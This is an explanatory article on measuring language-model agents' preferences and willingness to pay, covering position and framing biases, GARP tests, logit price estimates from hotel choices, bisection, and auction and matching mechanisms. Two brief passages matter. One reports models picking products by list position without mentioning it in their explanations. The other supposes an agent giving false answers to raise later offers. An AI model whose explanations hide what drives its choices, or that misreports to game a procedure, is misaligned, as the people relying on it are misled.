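| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

Cherep and colleagues describe the models as strongly biased, but responding to ratings and prices is not a bias in itself. An agent that knows nothing about its user has little else to go on, while people can choose the product whose colour or brand they like. Even some of the persuasive lines contain relevant information. The most effective was that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, and the next most effective was the offer of a second item free. A further test with larger gaps gave better evidence of a problem. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the price had only a modest effect on the choice, and a one-point gap in ratings rarely had a significant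 effect. The models seemed to respond to which product was better rated or cheaper, but not much to the size of the difference.

The agents also seemed to consider one feature at a time. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93 when the ratings were equal. Similarly, when the prompt said the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice and ratings mattered much less. If a guest mentions a budget, such an agent could book them a much worse room to save a few dollars.

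These agents chose between two products, but a real search returns many more. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal reported a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 each picked from the same list of 20 products. The request contained only search words, such as "coffee beans". Each model made 50 picks in each of six searches, and no search produced the same favourite for all three models.

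Each model chose fairly consistently. On average, Sonnet picked its favourite product 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. Haiku and Sonnet often chose the product with the most reviews, while Opus called its choice "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 explanations. A model can therefore choose the same product repeatedly without any information about what the shopper wants.

The favourites also depended on information the models could not check. Haiku and Sonnet usually chose a water bottle that the catalogue listed with 447,221 reviews. The maker's page showed only 6,537.

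The journal also reports a separate test of eight skincare searches in which the list was reversed, so that the first product came last. All three models almost stopped choosing that product in a search for sunscreen, and Haiku and Opus did the same for lip balm. Across the eight searches, Haiku chose the product 28 times out of 80 in the original order and 11 out of 80 in the reversed order. Sonnet's count fell from 15 to 11, which could be chance. None of the models mentioned position in its explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the effect.

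### Dividing a budget

Another way to test consistency is to let an agent divide a budget between goods at different prices. Suppose a hotel guest's agent has HK$1,200 to spend on dinners and massages. On Monday, dinners cost HK$100 and massages HK$200, and it buys two dinners and five massages. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys five dinners and two massages. Tuesday's purchases would have cost HK$900 on Monday, so the agent's Monday choice seems to show that it prefers Monday's purchases. But Monday's purchases would also have cost HK$900 on Tuesday, so its Tuesday choice suggests the opposite preference.

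These choices violate the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which rules out such contradictions, including those across a longer chain of purchases. A 1967 theorem shows that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced it, leaving aside trivial functions such as one that values everything equally.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how serious the violations are. It is 1 for consistent choices and 0.75 in this example, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost at least 75% of what the agent spent. People often fail the test too. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analysed an experiment in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP across 50 budgets, and the average index was 0.87.

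Language models have done well on such tests. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models divided budgets very consistently and sometimes scored higher than people. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

A high GARP score is little evidence that the choices suit anyone. An agent that always spends half its budget on dinners and half on massages satisfies GARP perfectly, even if the guest it is buying for hates massages. The test also doesn't rule out framing effects, since a model could choose consistently under each of two wordings but buy very different things depending on the wording.

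### Whether choices predict effort

Preferences that look consistent in a test may not guide a model's behaviour elsewhere. Abels and colleagues found that models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference tests than their play in games suggested.

In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, the model's preferred outcomes did not reliably produce better entries in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The 95% confidence interval for those entries' win rate was 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible.

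Readers of the study have suggested other explanations. One is that the models were already writing as well as they could, but telling them to try harder improved their work. Offering a preferred outcome did not raise it above the standard that the models easily beat when told to try harder. Another is that the outcomes were too unimportant, but larger differences in how highly a model ranked them did not help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no clear effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

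The models may not have believed in the competition, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful causes in the same kind of prompt lowered the quality of the work, so the models responded to what the prize would fund. But a model trained to avoid helping with harmful projects might do worse work for one even if it thinks the competition is fictional. Training could also have weakened any link between preference and effort by rewarding good work whatever its purpose. The study had no human comparison, and people might not write a better essay for a cause they like either.

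Nahum, Sklar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher and also did them better. The correlation between rated motivation and performance was between 0.33 and 0.41. But the tasks differed, so a model may simply have given higher ratings to the tasks it was good at.

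Nahum and colleagues also changed the incentives while keeping the task the same. Promising a $1,000 reward made models much more likely to choose a task, but prompts meant to motivate them did not consistently improve their work. Calling the task meaningless made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An agent's choice of the harbour room may therefore help predict what it will recommend to a guest, but may not help predict how hard it will look for a good price.

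## Estimating prices and values from choices

When options have prices, researchers can work out money values from an agent's choices. They don't have to ask about prices directly, a method that drew conflicting answers from models.

### From coefficients to dollars

Suppose an agent chooses many times between pairs of rooms that differ in view and price. A *logit model* gives each room a utility,

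V = β × view + γ × price,

where view is 1 for a room with a sea view and 0 for a room without one. The probability of choosing one room over another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with V as each room's score. Software finds the values of β and γ that best reproduce the agent's choices.

Suppose it finds that a sea view adds 0.6 units of utility and that γ, the price coefficient, is −0.02 per dollar. Dividing the first by the negative of the second gives the agent's WTP for the view:

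WTP = −β / γ = 0.6 / 0.02 = $30.

If the view costs $30 extra, the price cancels its appeal, and the model predicts that the agent will take the view in half of choices. The model predicts 60% at $10 extra and 40% at $50 extra.

Bradley–Terry scores alone cannot be converted to money, because their spacing depends on how noisy the agent's choices are. Dividing the view's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient cancels the noise. Halving the temperature doubles both coefficients, to 1.2 and −0.04, but the view is still worth $30. However, when the price coefficient is near zero, a small error in it can change the estimate greatly. If it were −0.002 instead of −0.02, the same view would be worth $300.

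The method assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, that each feature adds the same value regardless of the others, and that one set of coefficients applies to every choice. The second assumption fails if, for example, a harbour view is worth more on a high floor, unless the researcher adds a term for that interaction.

Forced choices between two goods can't show the most an agent would pay for either, because any value the two share cancels out. Measuring that maximum requires giving the agent the option of buying nothing. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, gave DeepSeek this option when it played a company buying hospital data. In each of 24 rounds, it chose one of two datasets or no purchase. When it played a hospital, it accepted or rejected 24 offers. But the researchers also told the buyer how sensitive to price it was, so the resulting values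 partly reflect their instructions.

### What hotel choices imply

Reusens and colleagues applied the method to rooms with six features and five possible prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. There are 480 such rooms, and each appeared once in the 240 pairs. Three models answered every pair in both orders at temperature 0, for a total of 480 calls per model. The researchers fitted the choices from each order separately, and the table shows both estimates of WTP in Hong Kong dollars. The last column comes from Masiero, Heo and Pan's 2015 study of people, from which the experiment copied its list of features.

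| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
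| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, but valued club access and free cancellation much more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale, not as correct answers. Some estimates depended heavily on the order of the rooms. GPT-4o's value for the view tripled when the rooms swapped places, although its values for the smartphone and free cancellation hardly changed.

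The researchers measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features explain nothing beyond a habit of answering A or B, and 1 if they predict every choice perfectly. It averaged 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. The researchers left out four smaller models because their fits were too poor, their position habits too strong or their values too illogical.

The estimates changed greatly when the prompt included information about the guest. Adding three past choices in which the guest took the more expensive room raised the estimated value of club access to 6.4 times its original level for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimate was HK$92,562, far beyond the range the experiment tested, since no pair of rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. Estimates this large arise when the price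 coefficient is close to zero, so they show at most that price hardly affected the choices.

In other cases the method produced no usable prices. Gemini always booked the cheaper room for a student on a tight budget, so the best-fitting price coefficient was infinite and there was no estimate to report. When the prompt combined the business traveller with three expensive past choices, Gemini favoured higher prices, and the formula gave every amenity a negative value. Both patterns of choice make some sense as readings of the prompt.

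### Whether the framing problem goes away

The wording of the room descriptions also affected the estimates. Removing breakfast and cocktails from the club's description roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view's description nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. But a hotel could raise an agent's WTP just by writing more about a feature.

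Three paraphrases of the room descriptions changed Gemini's estimates a little and Llama's a lot, and some of Llama's values became negative. Switching the prices to US dollars or raising the temperature to 0.7 generally had less effect.

A larger study, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), found that inferred prices also depend on the format of the question. It had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, half with two options and half with three, and showed each task's options in two orders. Five models nearly always picked the hotel listed first, so their choices could not be used to infer prices. For 20 of the others, Kireyev estimated how much one extra point on a ten-point guest review score was worth for a room at $250 a night. The estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4 but $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest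 model in the same family. Studies of human bookings, which measure somewhat different things, put the value between zero and about $61.

These dollar figures depend on an assumption about how price works. Kireyev's estimates use the logarithm of price, so a 10% increase matters equally at $100 and $500. The formula becomes

WTP = (review coefficient ÷ size of price coefficient) × current price,

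and doubling the room price doubles the WTP. Strictly, this is a rate for small improvements. For a whole point, GPT-5.4's coefficients imply about $134 instead of $107, while Phi-4 Mini's imply nearly $18,000, far above any price in the experiment. A straight-line price effect fitted about as many models as the logarithmic one did.

Kireyev then changed the format for six models. Adding a mild description of the client raised the value of a review point in all six, in one case from $70 to $215. Letting the models reason before answering lowered the value in all five that did so, including Phi-4 Mini, where it fell from $1,020 to $147. The models' ranking by this value was more stable, with a correlation with the original ranking of at least 0.60 in every format and at least 0.89 when the answer was a single letter.

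Prices inferred from choices therefore still depend on framing. The method can separate out a habit of choosing by position, because each room appears in both positions. But it can't separate the appeal of the club from the appeal of its description if the club is always described in the same words. A good fit doesn't rule out this problem, since Gemini had the best fit of the three models in the hotel study and its value for the view still nearly doubled. To detect the problem, researchers have to vary the wording and repeat the estimate. Neither study asked for stated prices for the same rooms, so we can't tell from them whether inferred prices are more consistent than stated ones.

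### Price lists and bisection

A logit model needs hundreds of choices but estimates a value for every feature. A price list is simpler for valuing a single room. The agent says whether it would buy at each price, much as in an ascending clock auction, and the highest price it accepts is its estimated willingness to pay.

The method assumes a single switching point, so an agent that would buy at $30 would also buy at $29. People's answers often break this rule. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022) note in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* that some respondents switch back and forth and others never switch, which suggests high error rates. In their South African data, uncorrected order effects were large enough to distort the conclusions. A full list at least reveals some of these errors.

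*Bisection* uses the same assumption to skip most of the list. Suppose an agent's WTP is one of the 50 whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $50. If it would pay $26, its WTP is between $26 and $50, and if not, between $1 and $25. Either way, 25 amounts remain. The next five questions leave at most 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so six questions are enough. Doubling the number of amounts adds one question.

This method is fast, but it never checks one answer against another. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Early mistakes distort the estimate most. An agent that would pay $40 but wrongly refuses $26 will accept every later offer and end up with an estimate of $25, while a mistake on the last question shifts the estimate by only a dollar. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of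 a correct result to about 96%, but takes 18 calls in total.

Repeating a question corrects for mistakes only if they are random. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for a $3,000 water tax in every call, so a bisection would have ended at the top of the range. The first price can also anchor later answers, which economists call starting-point bias. Burone and Leitner (2025) study this bias in people's valuations of health in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*.

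A constant 95% is also optimistic, because an agent is most likely to make a mistake when the price is close to its true value. In 40% of choices, the agent in the sea-view example would pay $50 for a view worth $30 to it. Six answers can't locate such a noisy agent's value to the nearest dollar. Fitting a logit model to many answers across a range of prices would work better.

### When a false answer pays

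Bisection creates another problem when the answers have real consequences, because early answers determine later offers. In an example from *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019), a respondent chooses between a lottery ticket and a sure amount of money, with seven possible amounts, say $1 to $7. Bisection finds the amount worth as much to them as the ticket. The experimenter then picks one of the questions at random and carries out the respondent's answer.

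Suppose the ticket is worth $3 to the respondent. If they answer truthfully, they accept $4, keep the ticket when offered $2, and accept $3, for an average value of ($4 + $3 + $3) / 3, or $3.33. If they instead pretend the ticket is worth $5, they refuse $4 and accept the next offers of $6 and $5, for an average of ($3 + $6 + $5) / 3, or $4.67. Refusing $4 costs them $1 on that question but raises the next two offers from $2 and $3 to $6 and $5.

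An agent selling something for a client could do the same if it knew how its answers affected later offers. It has that opportunity when it negotiates in one long conversation, but not when it gets each question in a separate call with no description of the procedure.

The experimenter can remove the agent's motive to answer falsely by drawing a price before the first question and keeping it secret until the end. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the answers then determine only whether the agent buys, not what it pays. Suppose an agent values a room at $40 and the secret price is $30. If the agent falsely refuses to pay $26, its recorded willingness to pay is below $26, so it misses a purchase that would have left it $10 better off.

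Echenique and Prasad also propose a partial remedy in which the payment still depends on the search, but only on its final question. The chance of receiving the sure amount falls steeply as that amount rises. Respondents still exaggerate, but under the paper's assumptions the exaggeration is small and predictable enough for the experimenter to correct.

### Learning values from comparisons

Some decisions involve too many options to price one at a time. A student who has to pick five courses out of 25 has 53,130 possible schedules, and the value of a course may depend on which others the student takes. In a *comparison query*, the student sees two schedules and picks the one they prefer. Software can then fit a value function to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry approach described earlier, and estimate the value of schedules the student never compared.

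Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested whether a language model could answer these queries for a student using only a paragraph about the student's preferences. Each simulated student had numerical values for courses and combinations of courses, which Llama 3.1 8B turned into a first-person description that left out the exact numbers. A language model then read the description and answered about 300 queries per student.

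It agreed with the student's true values in roughly 72% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the models involved. Llama's accuracy was only about 60% without a template that made it list the relevant preferences before choosing. A short trial with OpenAI's o1 reached more than 80%, but the researchers stopped it because of the cost.

Even with so many wrong answers, the system found students schedules worth 19% more on average than the ones they would have received from their initial, error-prone course ratings. When the simulated students answered twenty comparisons themselves, the gain was 14%. The language model needed fifteen times as many queries for a somewhat larger gain, but the student had to write only one paragraph.

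The gain depended on how the system handled mistakes. It was 8% with a standard fitting method and 19% with a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method can recover the true values as long as more than half the answers are right. With a realistic number of queries, the answers have to be right more often than that. When they replaced the language model with simulated answers, 60% accuracy raised the value of the schedules by only 4%, and 55% accuracy lowered it by 14%.

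Simulated answers that were right 70% of the time produced a gain of 26.5%, a larger gain than the language model's, even though the model was slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that the simulated mistakes were independent, while a model that misreads a student's description may make the same mistake about many similar schedules.

The language model's accuracy fell most when a comparison depended on a numerical trade-off or on weighing several features together. Some of these mistakes may be due to the descriptions, which often don't settle a close comparison when they contain no numbers. Either way, this is a serious limitation for estimating prices, because willingness to pay is determined by close numerical trade-offs, such as whether a harbour view is worth another HK$400.

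The course system also used the students' numerical ratings to set its initial value function, and the comparisons only refined it. Because the experiment put no limit on class sizes, the system had to find a schedule that each student liked but did not have to allocate limited seats among them.

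## What auctions need that an ordering does not contain

When two students want the last seat on a course, or two guests want the last harbour room, somebody has to decide who gets it. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the agents' reports into an outcome, and sometimes into payments. Some mechanisms need only each agent's ranking of the options, which forced choices can supply. Others need amounts of money that can be compared across agents.

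### Orderings, lotteries and money

An ordering leaves out how far apart the options are. Choices among lotteries can show this for a single agent. Suppose an agent ranks the rooms harbour, city, courtyard, from best to worst. It can have the city room for certain, or a lottery that gives it the harbour room with probability p and the courtyard room otherwise. If it finds the two equally good at p = 0.7, and it ranks lotteries by their average utility, the city room's utility is 70% of the way from the courtyard room's to the harbour room's. Utilities of 0 for the courtyard room, 7 for the city room and 10 for the harbour room fit this, but so do 0, 700 and 1,000. Lottery choices therefore can't show whether one agent cares more about the harbour room than another does.

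Money provides a common unit. If one guest would pay at most $300 for the room and another at most $200, the room is worth $100 more to the first guest in money terms. That guest won't necessarily enjoy it more, since a business traveller on expenses can outbid a student who loves the view. When economists call an auction's result efficient, they usually mean that the item went to whoever was willing to pay the most for it.

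### Mechanisms that use orderings

Voting needs only orderings, and often just each voter's favourite. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the option you like less can only help it win, so the truthful vote is best. With more than two options, the truthful vote is not always best. Suppose five agents choose a hotel for a shared trip, and the hotel with the most votes wins. Two vote for the Peak and two for the Pier. The fifth likes the Garden best and the Pier second. If it votes for the Garden, the Peak and the Pier tie, but if it votes for the Pier, the Pier wins outright.

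Changing the voting rule does not solve this problem. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which states that no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options is strategy-proof in general, unless one voter dictates the result. Picking a voter at random and adopting that voter's favourite makes truthful voting best, but the result then depends heavily on chance.

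*Deferred acceptance* matches applicants to places, such as students to schools. Suppose guests' agents apply to hotels that each have one free room and rank guests by loyalty status. Each unmatched agent applies to its favourite hotel among those that have not rejected it. Each hotel provisionally keeps the highest-ranked guest who has applied so far and rejects the rest. This continues until every agent has a room or has run out of hotels, when the matches become final.

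*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives an equivalent description that makes it easier to see why a truthful ranking is best. The procedure is first run without agent A, with the hotels making the offers. A's menu, the set of hotels it can get, consists of every hotel that would rather have A than the guest it ends up with in that run, including any hotel left with nobody. A then gets the hotel it ranked highest on its menu. A's ranking doesn't affect the menu, so a truthful ranking gets A the hotel it most prefers from it.

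Suppose there is one other agent, B. The Peak prefers B to A, and the Pier prefers A to B. Without A, both hotels make B an offer. If B takes the Peak, A's menu contains only the Pier. If B takes the Pier, A's menu contains both hotels, because the Peak has no one and the Pier prefers A to B.

### Mechanisms that use money values

In a *second-price auction*, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values a room at $300. If the highest rival bid is $250, any bid above $250 wins the room for $250, and any bid below that misses the chance to get it for less than it is worth to the agent. If the highest rival bid is $350, the agent can win only by paying more than the room is worth to it. Bidding $300 gives the best result in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to know what its rivals will bid.

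The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure works the same way, except that a random price replaces the highest rival bid, so stating one's true value is best for the same reason.

*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments* extend the idea to decisions with many possible outcomes. Each agent reports a value for every outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays the harm it causes the others, which is the highest total they could have had without it, minus the total they actually get. Suppose three agents each want one room and report these values:

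| | Harbour room | City room |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $100 | $60 |
| Agent B | $80 | $30 |
| Agent C | $20 | $50 |

The best assignment gives A the harbour room and C the city room, for a total of $150. Without A, B would have taken the harbour room and C the city room, for a total of $130. With A present, B and C get $50 between them, so A pays the difference of $80. By the same calculation, C pays $40.

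To see why truth is best, write out an agent's gain:

gain = own value of the outcome + others' reported values of it − highest total the others could have without the agent.

The agent can't affect the last term. The mechanism maximises the sum of the values reported by the agent and the others, which is the same as maximising the agent's gain if its report is true. With a single room, VCG is a second-price auction.

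*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) points out that VCG requires agents to disclose their entire cost functions, and tries to run it on preference feedback instead.

Payments make the reported amounts believable. Without them, each agent could claim an enormous value. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reviews work on matching agents to items without payments, where the best truthful mechanisms use only rankings.

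### What the missing amounts are worth

Suppose a hotel has one free upgrade, and agents A and B each want it for their guest. The upgrade may be worth $10 to A's guest and $1 to B's, or $1 to A's and $10 to B's. Both agents prefer the upgrade to nothing either way, so the orderings are the same in both cases, but the efficient winner is A in the first and B in the second. Any rule that uses only orderings has to treat the two cases alike. If it always picks A, the upgrade yields $10 of value in the first case and $1 in the second. If it flips a coin, the upgrade yields an average of $5.50 in each.

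Asking the agents a thousand times to choose between the upgrade and nothing wouldn't help. Lotteries wouldn't help either, because an agent that wants the upgrade at all prefers the lottery with the better chance of winning it. But a single question with a price would be enough, because at $5 only the agent whose guest values the upgrade at $10 would accept.

Suppose two agents want the same room, and each agent's value for it is independently equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the winner is chosen at random, the winner's value averages 1/2. If the agents bid truthfully, the room goes to the one who values it more, and the winner's value averages 2/3.

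A single take-it-or-leave-it price falls between these figures. Suppose the hotel offers the room to A at a price of 1/3 and, if A refuses, to B at the same price. An agent accepts if its value is above 1/3, which has a probability of 2/3, and the average value of an agent that accepts is also 2/3. A therefore contributes 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. B gets an offer only when A refuses, which has a probability of 1/3, so B contributes 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27. The total is

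4/9 + 4/27 = 16/27 ≈ 0.593.

No other single price does better. At a price of p, the same calculation gives (1 − p)(1 + p)²/2, which is highest at p = 1/3.

Part of the remaining loss comes from leaving the room empty when both agents refuse, which happens one time in nine. If the hotel asks only A, at a price of 1/2, and gives the room to B for free when A refuses, the average rises to 0.625.

In *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2011) found the best possible auction in which each agent answers one yes-or-no question. Agent A says whether it would pay 1/3 for the item, and agent B says whether it would pay 2/3. If only A says yes, A wins and pays 1/3. Otherwise B wins, paying 2/3 if both said yes and nothing if A said no. Both agents do best by answering truthfully.

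| What the agents report | Average value achieved | Share of the possible improvement on a random winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a random winner | 0.500 | 0% |
| Yes or no to a price of 1/3, asked in turn | 0.593 | 56% |
| A answers yes or no to a price of 1/2, B reports nothing | 0.625 | 75% |
| A answers yes or no to 1/3, B to 2/3 | 0.648 | 89% |
| Full truthful bids | 0.667 | 100% |

One well-chosen question per agent thus recovers most of what bids add. More questions reduce the remaining loss. Blumrosen and colleagues show that with k possible answers per agent, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/k². However, the prices in the table are good only because the hotel knows how the agents' values are distributed.

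### Worst-case losses from rankings

Computer scientists use *distortion* to measure how much utility a rule can lose by relying on rankings alone. It is the largest possible ratio of the best outcome's total utility to the total utility of the outcome the rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 3 may achieve only a third of the available utility.

Without further assumptions, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In the upgrade example, the guest who goes without could value the upgrade at $10 million instead of $10. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) gives a similar example with two voters and two candidates. Many results therefore assume that each agent's utilities for all the options add up to 1. This assumption removes differences in how much agents care overall, which an auction is meant to measure.

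The ratio can be large even then. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, half the voters prefer option a and half prefer option b, so a rule based only on these rankings could pick a. Suppose the voters who prefer a are almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Option b then has about three times the total utility of a.

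The table shows the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee. Figures marked "about" give the rate of growth and leave out constant factors.

| Problem | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on m options, utilities add up to 1 | About m² | About √m |
| Giving n agents one item each, utilities add up to 1 | About n² | About √n |
| Dividing goods among n agents, utilities add up to 1 | n | n |
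| Voting when costs are distances | 3 | Between 2.11 and 2.14 |

The simplest way to achieve m² is to elect the option with the most first places. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for it, so its total utility is at least the number of voters divided by m². No option's total can exceed the number of voters.

The row on dividing goods is the closest to an auction and has the least encouraging result. *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* (2021) shows that no rule based on complete rankings can guarantee a distortion below n, which is what giving everything to one arbitrary agent achieves.

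The last row assumes that voters and options have positions, as on a political spectrum, and that each voter's dissatisfaction equals their distance from the winner. Its bounds are much lower because distances limit how strongly one voter can feel relative to another. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports these bounds for elections in which all the options are known from the start.

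These are worst cases, and typical losses can be far smaller. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues calculated exact figures for a family of randomised voting rules with up to five options in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), and found them significantly better than the general bounds suggest. A little numerical information also helps. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a result in which adding one numerical question per voter to the rankings reduces distortion from about m² to about m.

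Noisy choices can contain some of this information too. If an agent's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the agent picks an option more often the more strongly it prefers that option. Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that the lowest achievable distortion is then about β/2 for large β, where β measures how closely choices follow utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives one randomised rule a bound of about 1.3 when β is 2 and 5 when β is 10. More decisive choices therefore reveal less about strength of preference. But to compare two agents this way, we have to assume that their choices are equally noisy, since a lower temperature also makes choices more decisive.

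### How much posted prices guarantee

The price of 1/3 in the hotel example is half of 2/3, the expected highest value. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) gives a short proof that a price set this way achieves at least half the best possible average value for any number of bidders, as long as their values are independent.

Call the expected highest value E and the price p = E/2, and let π be the probability that the room is sold. The value achieved is the seller's revenue plus the buyers' gains. The revenue averages pπ. With a probability of at least 1 − π, the room is still available when the bidder with the highest value gets an offer, and that bidder then gains at least E − p on average, which equals p. Adding the two gives at least

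pπ + p(1 − π) = p = E/2.

The hotel's 16/27 is 89% of 2/3, much better than this guarantee. The guarantees also improve if all the bidders' values come from the same distribution. *Asymptotically Optimal Welfare of Posted Pricing for Multiple Items with MHR Distributions* (2021) puts them at about 63% for a fixed price and 74.5% if the seller can change the price between offers.

*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) points out that a posted price can't reveal which bidder has the highest value. For example, at a price of 1/3, an agent who values the room at 0.4 can take it before an agent who values it at 0.9 gets an offer.

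The seller also has to know enough to set the price. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) shows that just one sample value from each bidder's distribution is enough to guarantee half the best possible average. But these samples are money values, so a seller who has seen only past choices would first have to estimate values from those choices.

### Replacing a bid with a menu

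Second-price auctions, VCG and deferred acceptance have the same structure. According to the *taxation principle*, any strategy-proof mechanism amounts to showing each agent a menu of outcomes with prices and giving it the option it likes best. The menu may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea to papers from 1979 and 1981.

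Suppose the other agents' reports are fixed, and agent A could get the same room for $250 with one report or $200 with another. If the $250 report were the true one, A would do better to submit the other, so truthful reporting would not always be best. For truthful reporting to always be best, the price can therefore depend only on what A gets. The true report must also lead to A's best option at these prices, because otherwise A would do better with a different report.

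In a second-price auction, the menu is the room at the highest rival bid, or nothing. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the random draw sets the price. In deferred acceptance, the menu is a list of hotels without prices. The VCG example gives each agent this menu:

| | Harbour room | City room | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $80 | $50 | Harbour room, for a gain of $20 |
| Agent B | $90 | $50 | Nothing |
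| Agent C | $80 | $40 | City room, for a gain of $10 |

Each agent could pick from its priced menu instead of bidding, and the result would be the same as if it had reported all its values. An agent that is bad at stating what a harbour room is worth may still be able to decide whether to take it for $80.

The designer still has to find the prices, which depend on the other agents' values. A's price for the harbour room is $80 because B and C would get a total of $130 without A but get only $50 with A. If no agent states a number, the designer has to get the information some other way, perhaps from past choices or by raising a price until only one agent wants the room, as in an ascending clock auction.

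*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) measures how much information it takes to specify which menu an agent faces. A single price is enough in an auction for one room, but when an agent can buy any combination of ten items, one menu can contain more than a thousand prices.

Menus are also subject to the biases that affect other choices. An agent that favours the first option on a list, or overreacts to a flattering description, can pick the wrong item even from a perfectly designed menu.

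### Agents whose values depend on the prompt

A theorem in Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), appears to undermine all of this for language models. Guo argues that VCG fails for agents whose preferences depend on their prompts. The two main premises are that an agent can prefer outcome a to outcome a′ under one prompt, π, and a′ to a under another, π′, and that the agent knows its own valuation under whichever prompt it has received. Guo concludes that for some assignment of prompts, truthful reporting is not the best strategy for at least one agent.

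In the proof, the agent has prompt π and so prefers a, but it reports the valuation it would have under π′. The mechanism then picks a′. Let D be how much more the agent values a than a′, and S how much more the other agents value a than a′. Guo calculates that the false report changes the agent's gain by S − D, so the agent benefits from lying whenever S is larger than D.

This calculation uses a payment rule with the wrong sign. Guo defines the payment as the others' total with the agent present minus their total without it, but a VCG payment is the total without the agent minus the total with it. With the correct sign, the false report changes the agent's gain by −(S + D). The mechanism picked *a* under truthful reports because *a* had the higher total value, so S + D can't be negative and the agent can't benefit from the false report.

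The reversed rule would fail for ordinary bidders too. Suppose two agents value a room at $300 and $200. Under the rule, the winner would receive the other agent's bid instead of paying for the room. If the first agent bid $300, the second could bid $301, win a room it values at $200, and receive $300 as well.

The proof also doesn't depend on the change of prompt. The agent's true valuation is the one under π throughout, and π′ only suggests a false report, which an agent with a single fixed valuation could also submit. The standard argument for truthful bidding in VCG covers every possible false report, including this one, so the theorem doesn't refute it.

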